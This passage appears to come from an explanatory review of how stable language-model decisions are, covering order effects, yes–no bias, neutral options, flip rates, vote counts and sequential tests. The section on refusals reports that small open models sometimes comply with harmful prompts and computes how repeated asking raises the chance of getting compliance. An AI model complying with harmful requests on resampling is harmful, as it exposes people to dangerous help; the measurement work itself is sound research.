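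The evidence does support the weaker claim that order effects can coexist with stable preferences. GPT-4o's answers at $1,000 and $10,000 depended on the sum, not the letter, so its answer at $3,000 is no reason to think its choices are arbitrary.

### Why averaging probabilities can mislead

Averaging the log-odds over both orders removes a fixed pull exactly. If d is the log-odds without the pull and b is the size of the pull, the two orders give d + b and d − b, which average to d. Averaging the choice probabilities generally doesn't recover the probability without the pull. For example, if d = 1 and b = 3, the log-odds are 4 in one order and −2 in the other, so the choice probabilities are 0.98 and 0.12. Their average is 0.55, but the probability without the pull would be 0.73.

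In general, averaging the probabilities gives odds of

(exp(d) + cosh b) / (exp(−d) + cosh b),

where cosh b is the average of exp(b) and exp(−b). If b is zero, this simplifies to exp(d), the correct odds. As b grows, the two cosh terms dominate and the odds approach 1. The table shows the resulting choice probabilities.

| Value difference, d | No pull | b = 1 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 60% | 52% |
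| 1 | 73% | 69% | 55% |
| 3 | 95% | 93% | 75% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 94% |

The average always stays on the correct side of one half, so this shrinkage doesn't move the indifference point. But it distorts distances, most severely near a tie. With b = 3, true margins of 1 and 5 appear as 0.20 and 2.76, so the larger margin looks almost fourteen times the smaller instead of five times. A scale fitted to averaged choices will therefore put close options too near each other and make the model look more indifferent than it is.

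In the teacher's biased example, essay A won 48 of 50 runs when shown first and 10 of 50 when shown second. The log-odds of A winning are therefore 3.18 in the first order and −1.39 in the second. Their average, 0.90, corresponds to a win rate of 71 percent, while pooling all 100 runs gives 58 percent.

With few runs, averaging over both orders can completely hide a real preference. If we run a prompt ten times in each order, as Mazeika and colleagues did, a model with d = 1 and b = 3 will answer "A" in all 20 runs about 23 percent of the time. The average would then show perfect indifference.

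Such unanimous results also make the log-odds infinite, so we can't average them. If the model answers immediately, we can use the probabilities of the answer tokens instead. Otherwise, we can fit a logistic regression to many pairs, with one term for value and another for position. This works well if the position effect is about equally strong for every pair. Both methods assume that the effects of value and position add up. Two orders give only two measurements for two unknowns, so no measurement is left to check that assumption.

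### When new wording changes the values

Averaging over order cannot reveal a wording effect that is present in both orders. *Utility Engineering* reported the rates at which GPT-4o appeared to trade lives in one group for lives in another, which were among the study's most striking results. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic who had rerun parts of the study suspected that such a wording effect had exaggerated these rates.

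The critic first asked GPT-4o mini to choose between saving a Muslim person from a terminal illness and receiving $30. The model chose the money 68 percent of the time when it was option B. When the order was reversed, so that saving the life was option B, it chose to save the life 99.999 percent of the time. Averaging the two probabilities of saving the life gives 66 percent. Averaging their log-odds gives 5.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.5 percent. The second figure depends heavily on one extreme probability, but it suggests that a strong bias towards option B masked a clear preference for saving the life.

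The study's first author tried the same prompt and found that the model chose the life more than 95 percent of the time. The critic then repeated it and got two different results from identical requests. Sometimes the model favoured the money by about 60 to 40, and sometimes it favoured the life by about 90 to 10. A single set of token probabilities from a commercial service may therefore be a poor basis for estimating a margin.

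The critic's main objection was that the prompts left out part of what each option meant. A typical prompt compared saving 600 Christians with saving 500 Muslims, but didn't say what would happen to the group the model did not choose. When asked why it chose the $30, GPT-4o mini wrote as if it were comparing two pieces of news, and gave no sign of recognising that taking the money meant letting someone die. The critic therefore added the missing outcome to each option, so that in one the Christians were saved and the Muslims died, and in the other the reverse happened.

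| GPT-4o's implied rate of exchange | Original wording | Both fates stated |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The ranking of the groups stayed the same, but the gaps between them became much smaller. When the prompt stated both outcomes, GPT-4o mini also chose the life over the $30 more than 99.9 percent of the time, whichever option came first.

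The first author replied that the prompts were meant to compare states of the world relative to an assumed baseline, and that stating more about each outcome changes those states, so the two wordings needn't produce the same values. The author also reported that letting the models reason first brought the rates much closer to one. The author repeated the argument about indifference to explain the order effects, and the critic found it plausible.

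The reply may explain why the figures differ, but it also limits what the original figures show. If the question was about how welcome a piece of news is, a rate of 6.2 does not show that GPT-4o would sacrifice six Americans to save one Japanese person. The rate is a less reliable finding than the ranking, since only the ranking persisted after rewording.

### Separating the pulls in a yes–no question

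Several things can influence a model's answer to a yes–no question at once, because "yes" is a word, has a position in the list of answers, and expresses a kind of verdict. Huang (2026) separated these effects in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, using 20 moral dilemmas on subjects such as assisted dying and redistribution. In each dilemma, one course of action breaks a moral rule for the greater good and the other keeps to the rule. Ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families answered in 23 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning they allowed. Huang made 1.35 million calls, all at temperature 1. The main analysis used 18 of the dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the two about a vet.

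Some prompts asked whether the model approved of the rule-breaking course, and others replaced "approve" with "oppose". A model that answers "yes" to one should answer "no" to the other. Huang also varied which answer the prompt listed first. Huang measured bias toward "yes" or "no" by taking the share of answers that supported the rule-breaking course when "yes" meant support, and subtracting the share that supported it when "no" meant support. A consistent model scores 0, one that always answers "yes" scores 1, and one that always answers "no" scores −1.

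Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91 when the prompt listed "yes" first, so it answered "no" to nearly everything. A bias towards the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a bias towards whichever answer came last accounted for −0.21. When "no" came first, the two biases opposed each other and the score was −0.49. These estimates are based on incomplete data, because only 43 percent of the matched sets of four prompts had readable answers to all four.

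GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased on the same test, at −0.08. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with the labels A and B, and varied which label meant "yes", which came first and which verb the question used. Luna then showed a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative answer. With a bias of that size, it would support the rule-breaking course in an evenly balanced dilemma 71 percent of the time when asked about approval and 29 percent of the time when asked about opposition. Luna also favoured the affirmative answer with other labels and at every level of reasoning tested, with a bias of between 0.16 and 0.42.

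This result depends partly on how Huang reversed the meaning of the questions. In a further test, Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping one verb. Luna's pull fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, and the confidence intervals included zero. The larger figure may partly reflect how Luna handles "approve" and "oppose" rather than a general preference for agreeing.

All 23 configurations showed at least one pull whose 95 percent interval excluded zero, and 20 still did after correction for the number of tests and exclusion of very small effects. The number of calls makes these results look more precise than they are, because more calls improve the estimate for each dilemma, but there were at most 18 dilemmas to generalise from.

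Reasoning reduced some pulls but not others. It moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's score 0.70 closer to zero. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly eliminated the pull towards a position but left the pull towards a word. The low-effort settings often made no difference to what the models did. Sonnet 4.6, for example, produced no reasoning on 96.5 percent of its low-effort calls.

### When a small bias means robustness

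The average bias depends on which dilemmas an experimenter chooses. If every dilemma has a clear answer for the model, even a strong tendency towards one response will rarely change a verdict. Huang therefore needed to measure how close each dilemma was without relying on yes–no answers, and asked the models to rate how acceptable each course of action was, using 24 variations of scale and wording. The difference between the two ratings, θ, runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the model favours breaking the rule.

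The study then fitted this formula to the yes–no answers:

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s), where σ is the logistic curve.

Here p₊ is the probability that the model supports the rule-breaking option when the word or position being tested goes with that option, and p₋ is the probability when it goes with the other option. The framing shifts the tipping point by m, measured in units of θ, and s is the width of the curve, like β in the psychometric function. In the notation used for GPT-4o and the car, d is θ/s and b is m/s. Fitting the formula therefore separates value from bias on the log-odds scale and avoids the shrinkage that comes from averaging probabilities.

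Suppose m and s are both 0.2. When the model rates the two courses equally, p₊ is 73 percent and p₋ is 27 percent, a gap of 46 points. When θ is 0.8, the probabilities are 99.3 and 95.3 percent, a gap of 4 points. The framing moves the log-odds by the same amount in both cases, but this changes the probability less when it is already near 0 or 100 percent. The models' answers followed this pattern, with the largest gaps near the tipping point and almost none where the models clearly favoured one course.

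A small average bias can therefore mean different things. For GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning, 17 of the 18 dilemmas were near the tipping point, where a pull would have been easy to see, so its estimated m of only −0.03 for the choice of word is good evidence of robustness. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small average bias, but only three dilemmas were near its tipping point. The fit suggested a pull of 1.2 log-odds towards "no" and another of 0.4 towards the first answer, but these had little effect on the clear dilemmas, which kept the average small. For Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning, s was only 0.03, and its verdicts changed so abruptly that its susceptibility could not be determined from the data.

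Huang argues that s is not just another name for temperature. Every call used temperature 1, but s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95. In a separate test on an open model, s was between 0.27 and 0.30 without reasoning and fell by about half with reasoning, with the temperature unchanged. Temperature can affect s, as it can affect any slope, but it can't explain differences between models run at the same temperature.

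The value of s also depends on how a model uses the rating scale. If two models give the same yes–no answers, the one that gives more extreme ratings will have a larger s. Comparing s between models is therefore less informative than comparing it between two framings of the same question for one model.

These results weaken the idea that a pull towards an answer is simply how models express indifference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had all 18 dilemmas near its tipping point and GPT-5.4 mini had 17, yet their word effects were −0.70 and −0.03 respectively. A pull can decide the answer when a dilemma is near a model's tipping point, but being near that point does not cause the pull.

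Huang also points out that models usually took a side when they answered in their own words. Two other models, acting as judges, both found a clear decision in 97.5 percent of 23,035 free-text answers, and these decisions agreed well with the ratings (a median correlation of 0.87). This agreement suggests that the models had real leanings that the yes–no format hid. The high rate of clear decisions is weaker evidence, because at least one version of the prompt told the model that it must decide, so even an indifferent model would have had to pick a side there.

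### What happens when "neither" is an answer

If models answer "A" to express indifference, they should stop doing so when the prompt includes a neutral answer. The clearest test would be to find pairs on which a model answers "A" in both orders, add "no preference" to the options, and check whether the model chooses it more often on those pairs than on others. Researchers have mostly used neutral answers to study other questions, and their results differ widely.

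Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. The models could choose a value or give a neutral answer, either "Equal Preference" or "Depends". Between 48 and 100 percent of answers were neutral, depending on the model. In concrete dilemmas where these values conflicted, Mistral's 8B models nearly always gave neutral answers, while Llama models mostly picked a side.

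These rates do not measure how often the models were indifferent. Someone with firm views could reasonably answer "Depends" when asked whether truthfulness matters more than privacy, because the answer may vary with the situation. "Equal Preference" is closer to indifference than "Depends", which is more like a request for more detail.

Mahajan and colleagues then ranked the values by each model's abstract comparisons and again by its choices in the dilemmas, leaving out neutral answers. When the prompts forced a choice in both settings, the two rankings often agreed poorly. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation was about 0.2, but it rose to about 0.7 when the abstract questions allowed neutral answers and the dilemmas still forced a choice. One likely reason is that the neutral answers removed comparisons in which the model had little basis for choosing.

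When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Too few choices may have remained to rank 16 values reliably. This is a simpler explanation than that the models' values in the abstract were unrelated to their choices in practice.

In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) studied social stereotypes, where neutral answers can have another meaning. They asked open models to choose between two people, groups or statements, and sometimes added "Prefer not to answer" as a third option. The table shows how often ten of the models chose this option in questions about gender. It also shows how many models' remaining choices became at least five percentage points more or less one-sided when the option was added. One-sidedness is the gap between the two sides' shares of these choices, so it is 0 for an even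 split and 100 if every choice goes the same way.

| Set of questions | Neutral answers | More one-sided | Less one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet (stereotypes) | 0.4–20% | 1 model | 0 |
| RedditBias (stereotypes) | 0.5–44% | 4 models | 0 |
| BBQ (stories that leave out the answer) | 81–99.7% | 0 | 9 models |
| DiscrimEvalGen (who should receive a benefit) | 38–98% | 2 models | 4 models |
| DecodingTrust (who wrote an offensive sentence) | 0–84% | 3 models | 0 |

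Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that the neutral option has only a marginal effect on the remaining choices. Their figures support this for StereoSet, but 23 of the 50 results in the table changed by at least five points. The effect seems to depend on why a model declines. In RedditBias, the neutral option may have removed close comparisons and left those where the model had a stronger leaning. In BBQ, the story gives no evidence about which person is the right answer, so a model that notices this should decline however strongly it associates one group with the stereotype. Very few answers remained in BBQ, so their balance is hard to interpret.

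They are still right more broadly that a high rate of neutral answers does not show that a model has no leaning. A model's claim to be choosing at random is no more reliable as evidence. Marcuzzi and colleagues looked at cases where a model used words suggesting a random choice in both orders of the same question. A model choosing at random would pick the same person or statement in both orders half the time, and one that always answered "A" would never do so. In StereoSet, the ten models picked the same statement between 59 and 82 percent of the time, so content was still affecting their supposedly random choices.

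The judges that named winners between nearly equal answers were assessing quality, and the models that almost never replied "can't decide" were choosing between ordinary goods. These subjects are less sensitive than demographic groups and moral disputes, which developers often train models to treat carefully. That training could make models decline more readily on sensitive subjects, whether or not the options are close. Before using neutral answers to measure indifference, an experimenter would have to show that they become more common as the options approach a tie.

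### Order effects in models built to decide

Since September 2026, several companies and open-source developers have released *System One* models, which return a probability for each possible answer and write no text. The best known is Jev, from TypeSafe AI. Companies use these models for tasks such as routing requests and screening content. A program usually acts on their answers without a person checking them, so it matters whether a different order of options would have changed the result.

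In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested such models alongside ordinary language models that had to reply with a letter. They asked each BBQ question twice, the second time with the first two of its three answers swapped. The flip rate here is the share of questions on which the model chose a different answer after the swap. The ranges cover the 11 question categories.

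| Model | Type | Flip rate after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Von | Decision model | 0.0% |
| Jev | Decision model | 0.1–2.1% |
| Clef | Decision model | 5.4–9.5% |
| Laya | Decision model | 22–33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, without reasoning | Language model | 18–27% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | Language model | 40–67% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Language model | 38–73% |

Von never flipped because its scoring method does not depend on the order of the options. Run-to-run noise explains little of the variation among the others. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues shuffled the order in which they submitted the questions, about 0.5 percent of decisions changed overall, and 4.2 percent changed for the least stable model.

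They also separated position from label by moving the letters while leaving the answers in place. On questions about wealth and poverty, moving the letters changed 7.5 percent of Clef's choices, and swapping the answers themselves changed 9.5 percent. For Laya, the figures were 8.7 and 28.8 percent. Clef's flips came mainly from the letters and Laya's mainly from the positions, so the two models would need different remedies.

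A low flip rate can also mean that few decisions were close. Jev chose the "unknown" answer on 99.5 percent of the ambiguous BBQ questions, which left almost nothing to flip. Its probabilities still showed some leanings. When asked whether a judge or a line cook spoke proper English, which the story did not say, Jev gave 0.64 to "unknown", 0.36 to the judge and nothing to the cook.

Averaging over two orders can make response bias look like indifference. Mozo Quesada and colleagues presented 1,508 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first was more stereotypical than the second. Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning answered "yes" almost every time, so it identified the more stereotypical sentence with probability 1.000 when that sentence came first and 0.005 when it came second. The average is almost exactly one half, as it would be for an indifferent model. With reasoning turned off, the same model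 averaged 0.65, so it could distinguish the sentences to some extent. Its near-constant "yes" with reasoning on is therefore poor evidence that it found them equally stereotypical.

Most order flips occur when a model is unsure. In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026; not the Huang of the yes–no study) had Qwen3-8B choose among 20 options and also judge each option alone, which gave a measure of certainty that order could not affect. When the leading option's probability on this measure was below 0.8, shuffling the list changed more than a third of the answers. When it was at least 0.999, shuffling changed 7 percent. The probabilities from the full list did little to predict these changes, because the average for the chosen answer stayed between 0.93 and 0.995.

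Flips also become more common as the list of options grows. On one set of customer requests to a bank, shuffling changed 4.7 percent of Qwen3-8B's answers with two options and 17 percent with 20. Huang and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities over *cyclic shifts*, in which each option takes every position once. For options A, B and C, the three lists are ABC, BCA and CAB. This reduced the flip rates to 0.3 percent with two options and 10.3 percent with 20.

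With two options, cyclic shifts cover both possible orders, so averaging works much as the simple formula with d and b predicts. With 20 options, they cover only 20 of about 2.4 quintillion orders. That would still be enough if each position added a fixed amount to an option's score, but the neighbouring options matter too. When Huang and colleagues kept the three leading options in place and shuffled only the other 17, 15.3 percent of Qwen3-8B's answers changed. Shuffling only the leading three changed 14.0 percent. The positions of options with almost no chance of winning can therefore affect the result, which neither Luce's rule nor a fixed bias towards each position can account for.

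Their own method, *Runoff*, first scores each option alone and keeps the most likely ones, usually three or four. It then compares these in every cyclic shift of an order based on their scores. Runoff does not use the list's original order, so shuffling the list cannot change the answer if the model responds identically to identical requests. The table gives averages over five sets of questions.

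| Model | Flip rate: normal answer | Flip rate: cyclic shifts | Flip rate: Runoff | Accuracy: normal answer | Accuracy: Runoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 5.3% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 80.6% | 81.5% |
| Mercury Decide | 9.8% | 5.4% | 1.4% | 76.7% | 78.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.2% | 6.6% | 0.0% | 75.4% | 77.0% |

The remaining flips occur because Jev and Mercury Decide sometimes respond differently to identical requests. Jev flipped more often here than in the BBQ test, probably because these questions had more options and less often allowed "unknown" as an answer.

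Removing the effect of order leaves a close decision just as close. If two options are nearly tied, Runoff will choose the same one however the list is shuffled, but a small change in the wording of either option could still reverse the result.

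## Estimating how close a decision is to flipping

How close a decision is to flipping depends on what might flip it. The model's verdict on the teacher's two essays could change because the program draws a different token, because a busy server adds numbers in a different order, or because a colleague phrases the question differently. A verdict can withstand one of these changes but not another, so we need more than one way to estimate how close it is to flipping.

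| Estimator | What it requires | Flips it predicts | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin from one pass | Token probabilities and an immediate answer | Between runs of the same prompt, at any temperature | Models that reason before answering |
| Vote share over repeated runs | Many independent runs | Between runs of the same prompt, at the temperature tested | Temperature zero, near-unanimous verdicts, new wordings |
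| Share of harmless rewordings that change the verdict | Rewordings that people accept as equivalent | Between people who phrase the question differently | Too few rewordings, or unrepresentative ones |

### The logit margin from one pass

When a model answers immediately, we can calculate the margin from the probabilities it assigns to possible first tokens. We add up the probabilities of all the tokens that express answer A, such as "A" with and without a space before it, and do the same for B. The margin is the natural logarithm of A's total divided by B's. For example, if the totals are 0.56 for A and 0.41 for B, the margin is 0.31. The remaining 0.03 is the probability of replies that give neither answer.

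A single pass therefore gives the choice probability for that prompt more precisely than thousands of runs would. It is also useful at temperature zero, where we learn little from repeated runs.

However, the margin doesn't show how far rewording the prompt would move it. Two pairs of essays could both have a margin of 0.3, while the same rewording shifts one by 0.1 and the other by 2. The margin can also be hard to measure, because some services do not return token probabilities and others return only the top few, so the losing answer may be missing. Identical requests to a commercial service can also return different probabilities, so it is safer to average the margins from several requests.

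### The vote share over repeated runs

The vote share requires nothing but the verdicts. We run the whole process n times, each in a fresh conversation, and count how often A wins. The 95 percent interval for the choice probability is roughly the observed share plus or minus

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Near an even split, estimating the probability of a choice to within ±0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 384 runs (1.96² × 0.25/0.05²). That interval is about ±0.20 in log-odds. Narrowing it to ±0.025 in probability takes about 1,537 runs. These figures assume independent runs. If the service stores its first reply and returns it for later requests, those requests add no information.

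Researchers calculate several different "flip rates" from such runs. Suppose a model gives its less common verdict 5 percent of the time (p = 0.05). Then 5 percent of runs fall outside the majority, two runs disagree 9.5 percent of the time (2p(1 − p)), and the chance of seeing at least one change of verdict in 20 runs is 64 percent. All three figures describe the same decision, so we can't compare flip rates between studies without knowing which definition each study used.

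### The share of harmless rewordings that change the verdict

For the third estimator, we write a set of rewordings of the question, ask people to confirm that the rewordings all mean the same thing, and record the model's verdict on each. The result predicts the model's verdicts when different people ask the question in their own words.

Suppose the teacher's comparison has an average margin of 0.32 across all reasonable wordings, and the margins are normally distributed around that average with standard deviation s. The share of wordings for which B is the more likely verdict is then Φ(−0.32/s). That share is less than 0.1 percent if s is 0.1 and about 26 percent if s is 0.5.

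Running each rewording only once at temperature 1 mixes the effect of wording with sampling noise. Even if wording had no effect, B would win on about 42 percent of the rewordings. We can separate the two by using the logit margin for each wording, or the majority verdict over many runs. But more runs per wording don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing few wordings. If 3 of 20 rewordings change the verdict, the 95 percent interval for the true share runs from about 5 to 36 percent.

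Yagubyan tried two versions of a judging prompt on ten pairs of answers, with two judges and 20 runs for each combination. The majority verdict differed between the versions in 5 of the 20 cases (ten pairs for each of two judges). Some of these differences may be sampling noise, because two majority votes of 20 runs disagree about 30 percent of the time when p is 0.6, even with identical wording. The second version also told the judge to think step by step, so it changed the procedure as well as the wording.

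### What sampling whole runs adds when a model reasons first

Once a model has reasoned its way to a verdict, the final token mostly repeats it, so that token's margin doesn't reflect the chance that other reasoning would have led to a different verdict. In the earlier example, log-odds of 4.6 at the final token suggest one flip in 100 runs, but two complete runs would disagree 49 percent of the time.

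The smallest margin among the reasoning tokens is a poor measure of how close a decision is to flipping, since most close choices between tokens affect only the phrasing. Sampling whole runs at the model's normal temperature captures the variation in reasoning.

Averaging the final-token probabilities over the runs is slightly more precise than counting verdicts, but the gain is tiny when those probabilities are all close to 0 or 1. We can also read the runs to see where those with different verdicts diverged. If the reasoning is mostly about the argument in runs that ended in A, and mostly about the prose in runs that ended in B, the teacher may be able to settle the decision by stating which matters more.

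### How many runs a majority vote needs

If we only want to know which verdict is more likely, we can take a majority vote. The table shows how often the majority matches the more likely verdict.

| Choice probability (margin) | 1 run | 3 runs | 11 runs | 51 runs | 101 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (0.20) | 55% | 57% | 63% | 76% | 84% |
| 0.60 (0.41) | 60% | 65% | 75% | 93% | 98% |
| 0.70 (0.85) | 70% | 78% | 92% | over 99% | over 99% |
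| 0.90 (2.20) | 90% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Voting works well when it is least necessary. At p = 0.6, even 11 votes give the likelier verdict only about 75 percent of the time. To reach 95 percent, we need about

n = 2.7 × p(1 − p)/(p − ½)²

runs, which is about 65 at p = 0.6, 270 at 0.55 and 6,800 at 0.51.

The number of runs needed grows as the inverse square of the vote share's distance from a tie, because the random error in the share shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. When the distance is halved, the error must be halved too, which takes four times as many runs. For a small margin m, the formula simplifies to about 11/m², so the teacher's margin of 0.32 requires a little over 100 runs.

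### Stopping early with an indifference zone

We rarely know the margin in advance, so any fixed number of runs will be more than easy cases need and too few for close ones. If we instead check the 95 percent interval after every run and stop once it excludes one half, each check is another chance to be misled. If we continued indefinitely, even an exact tie would eventually appear to have a winner.

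The *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, avoids this problem. We first choose an *indifference zone*, a range of choice probabilities around one half, say 0.4 to 0.6, within which we would accept either verdict. After each run, we compare how probable the results so far would be if p were 0.6 and if it were 0.4. Each vote for A multiplies the ratio of these probabilities by 1.5, and each vote for B divides it by 1.5, so the ratio depends only on the difference between the two vote counts. To keep the error rate at the edges of the zone to at most 5 percent, we continue until the ratio reaches at least 19 to 1 in either direction. A lead of eight votes is enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 26.

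| Choice probability | Average number of runs | Chance of ending with the less likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | (exact tie) |
| 0.55 | 53 | 17% |
| 0.6 | 37 | 3.8% |
| 0.7 | 20 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 10 | almost zero |

A fixed vote would need about 75 runs to reduce the error at p = 0.6 to 3.8 percent, twice the average for the sequential test. If we stop when one verdict leads by k votes, the log-odds of stopping with A are exactly k times the margin, which is the log-odds of A in a single run. For the teacher's essays, the margin is 0.32, so stopping at a lead of eight gives log-odds of 2.6, and A wins 93 percent of the time.

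Narrowing the zone requires more runs. With a zone from 0.45 to 0.55, the required lead is 15 votes, and a decision with exactly even odds takes 225 runs on average instead of 64.

The test produces a verdict, but it can't establish that a decision is close, because one option will eventually lead by eight even when both are equally likely. To show that a decision is close, we need the whole confidence interval to lie inside the zone. With 384 runs and a zone from 0.4 to 0.6, any vote share between 0.45 and 0.55 would be enough.

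### Fifty judgments of the same pair

Yagubyan's June 2026 study shows these quantities in practice, although its two judges are now old models. Each judge compared 29 pairs of answers, each pair 50 times at temperature 1 and 10 times at temperature 0. Nearly all the answers were good, so close decisions were probably more common than in ordinary use. The flip rate here is the share of trials that didn't give the most common verdict.

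| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate, temperature 1 | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate, temperature 1 | 4% | 6% |
| Pairs with a flip rate above 20% | 8 | 8 |
| Pairs with no flips | 11 | 14 |
| Mean flip rate, temperature 0 | 2.8% | 7.9% |

(The counts of pairs with no flips come from the item-by-item results, but Yagubyan's summary gives 8 and 10.) The medians are much lower than the means because a minority of the pairs caused most of the flips.

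Yagubyan concludes that roughly one in seven evaluations would change if someone ran them again. This treats the share of trials that differ from the most common verdict as the chance that two runs disagree. But the item-by-item rates imply that two runs would disagree at least 18 percent of the time for either judge. The highest flip rate, 56 percent, can exceed half because the judge could also declare a tie. On that pair, "tie" was the most common of the three verdicts, with 44 percent of the trials.

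The flip rate also mixes position effects with sampling noise. Yagubyan defines consistency for a fixed order of the answers, but the main experiment randomised the order from trial to trial. The paper uses "A" both for GPT-4o-mini's answer and for whichever answer came first. Even without sampling noise, a judge would have a flip rate of about 44 percent if A meant a particular answer and the judge always picked the first position, or if A meant the first position and the judge always preferred the same answer. GPT-4o-mini's four least stable pairs had rates between 44 and 46 percent, which could reflect near-ties, position effects or both.

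Position effects could also explain the flips at temperature zero, which Yagubyan attributes to numerical differences on the server. If the order was also random in this test, a pair that the judge decided entirely by position would have a flip rate of about 38 percent over ten trials. Six such pairs out of 29 would produce GPT-4.1-mini's mean of 7.9 percent, and the judge flipped on seven pairs. Calculating the flip rate separately for each order would show whether position caused the flips.

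Yagubyan also drew smaller samples from the 50 trials to see how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single trial matched it 86.6 percent of the time, three trials reached 90 percent, and 11 reached 95 percent. These averages depend heavily on the easy pairs, so 11 trials should not be taken as a general rule. For the 15 pairs with mean flip rates of at least 10 percent, it took 15 trials to reach 90 percent, and even 50 didn't reach 95. For the closest pairs, the majority of all 50 trials is itself uncertain, because at p = 0.54 that majority is the less likely verdict more than a quarter of the time.

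Larger studies have measured the effects of repetition and order separately. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues) did so for 15 judges. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges at temperature zero, including the leading models of April 2026, and collected about 541,000 judgments. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had repeat reliability above 0.95, but one position won 69 percent of Qwen's comparisons and 62 or 63 percent of Gemini's, compared with the 50 percent expected from an unbiased judge. The paper also cites earlier work in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95 percent of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70 percent at temperature 1.

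### Refusals that change from run to run

The same model can also vary in whether it refuses a dangerous request. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

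Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 percent of prompts received more than one label across the 20 replies. This flip rate counts every prompt with at least one change, so it would rise with more runs. It also includes the effect of temperature. Among the five replies at temperature 1, the rate was between 13 and 24 percent, and at temperature zero it was between 5 and 12 percent. Across all 20 replies, treating partial help as refusal reduced the average rate from 24.9 to 11.4 percent, so more than half of the unstable prompts varied only between partial help and refusal.

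Some of the flips came from the labelling model, Claude. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies to each of 154 prompts, but Claude labelled the replies inconsistently for nine of those prompts. Larsen concludes that at least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature zero were labelling noise. If Claude were equally inconsistent on the other prompts, labelling noise alone would produce about 51 flips. For Llama 3.1 8B, Claude labelled only one of 643 sets of identical replies inconsistently.

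A single reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of its five replies 98.7 percent of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3 percent at temperature 1. These figures are slightly too high, because each reply counted toward the majority it was compared with. Agreement also varied by subject in an exploratory breakdown. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89 percent had less than 80 percent agreement, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

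A majority vote is the wrong summary if a user can keep asking. If a model complies with probability c, the chance that it complies at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − c)ᵏ. A model that refuses 95 percent of the time has a better than even chance of complying at least once in 14 attempts. Larsen found at least one compliant reply in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, and estimated that a typical one of these would take two attempts to get a compliant reply. An estimate that low means the models complied with many of these requests about half the time or more.

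### How irrelevant text moves the margin

Numerical differences and changes of order mostly flip close decisions, and other small disturbances should do the same.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, tested this on four small models that answer questions about images. They asked yes–no questions, such as whether an object was present, with and without an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. They measured the margin m as the log-odds of "yes" over "no". With the passage added, the new margin m′ was close to a straight-line function of the old one:

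m′ ≈ am + b.

| Model | a | b | Share of variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, four sets of questions | 0.48 to 0.55 | −0.92 to −1.15 | 0.74 to 0.90 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, four sets of questions | 0.56 to 0.62 | −1.13 to −1.61 | 0.74 to 0.86 |

On one set of questions, LLaVA had a = 0.55 and b = −1.05. Multiplying every margin by a makes the model less decisive, much as raising the temperature from 1 to 1.8 would, but doesn't change which answer is more likely. Adding b pushes every answer towards "no" and moves the tipping point to m = −b/a, or about 1.9. A question that LLaVA would have answered "yes" with a probability of up to 87 percent should therefore flip to "no".

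Flips became rarer as the original margin grew. The flip rate also depended greatly on how the prompt introduced the passage. On one set of questions, the passage with no introduction flipped 4.3 percent of Qwen2-VL-7B's answers, compared with 42 percent when the prompt introduced it as a caption "possibly related" to the image.

Wang and colleagues also tried to undo the effect by calculating (m′ − b)/a, with a and b estimated from other questions. On LLaVA's four sets of questions, this reduced flip rates from 17–36 percent to 6–15 percent. The straight line accounts for more than half of the flips. The rest come from variation between questions that the original margin doesn't predict.

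### Flips from numerical precision and compression

Computers can store a model's numbers in different 16-bit formats, which round differently. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran small models in two such formats, BF16 and FP16, always choosing the top-scoring token. They give an exact condition for a flip. If the change of format alters each logit z(v) by Δ(v), token v overtakes the leading token w when

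Δ(v) − Δ(w) > z(w) − z(v).

In one model, TinyLlama, a logit typically changed by about 0.026, so the difference between two changes was typically about 0.037. The text differed between formats on 59 of 100 maths problems. Where the texts first diverged, the median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases it was exactly zero. The median gap was 5.9 at comparable positions where the texts agreed.

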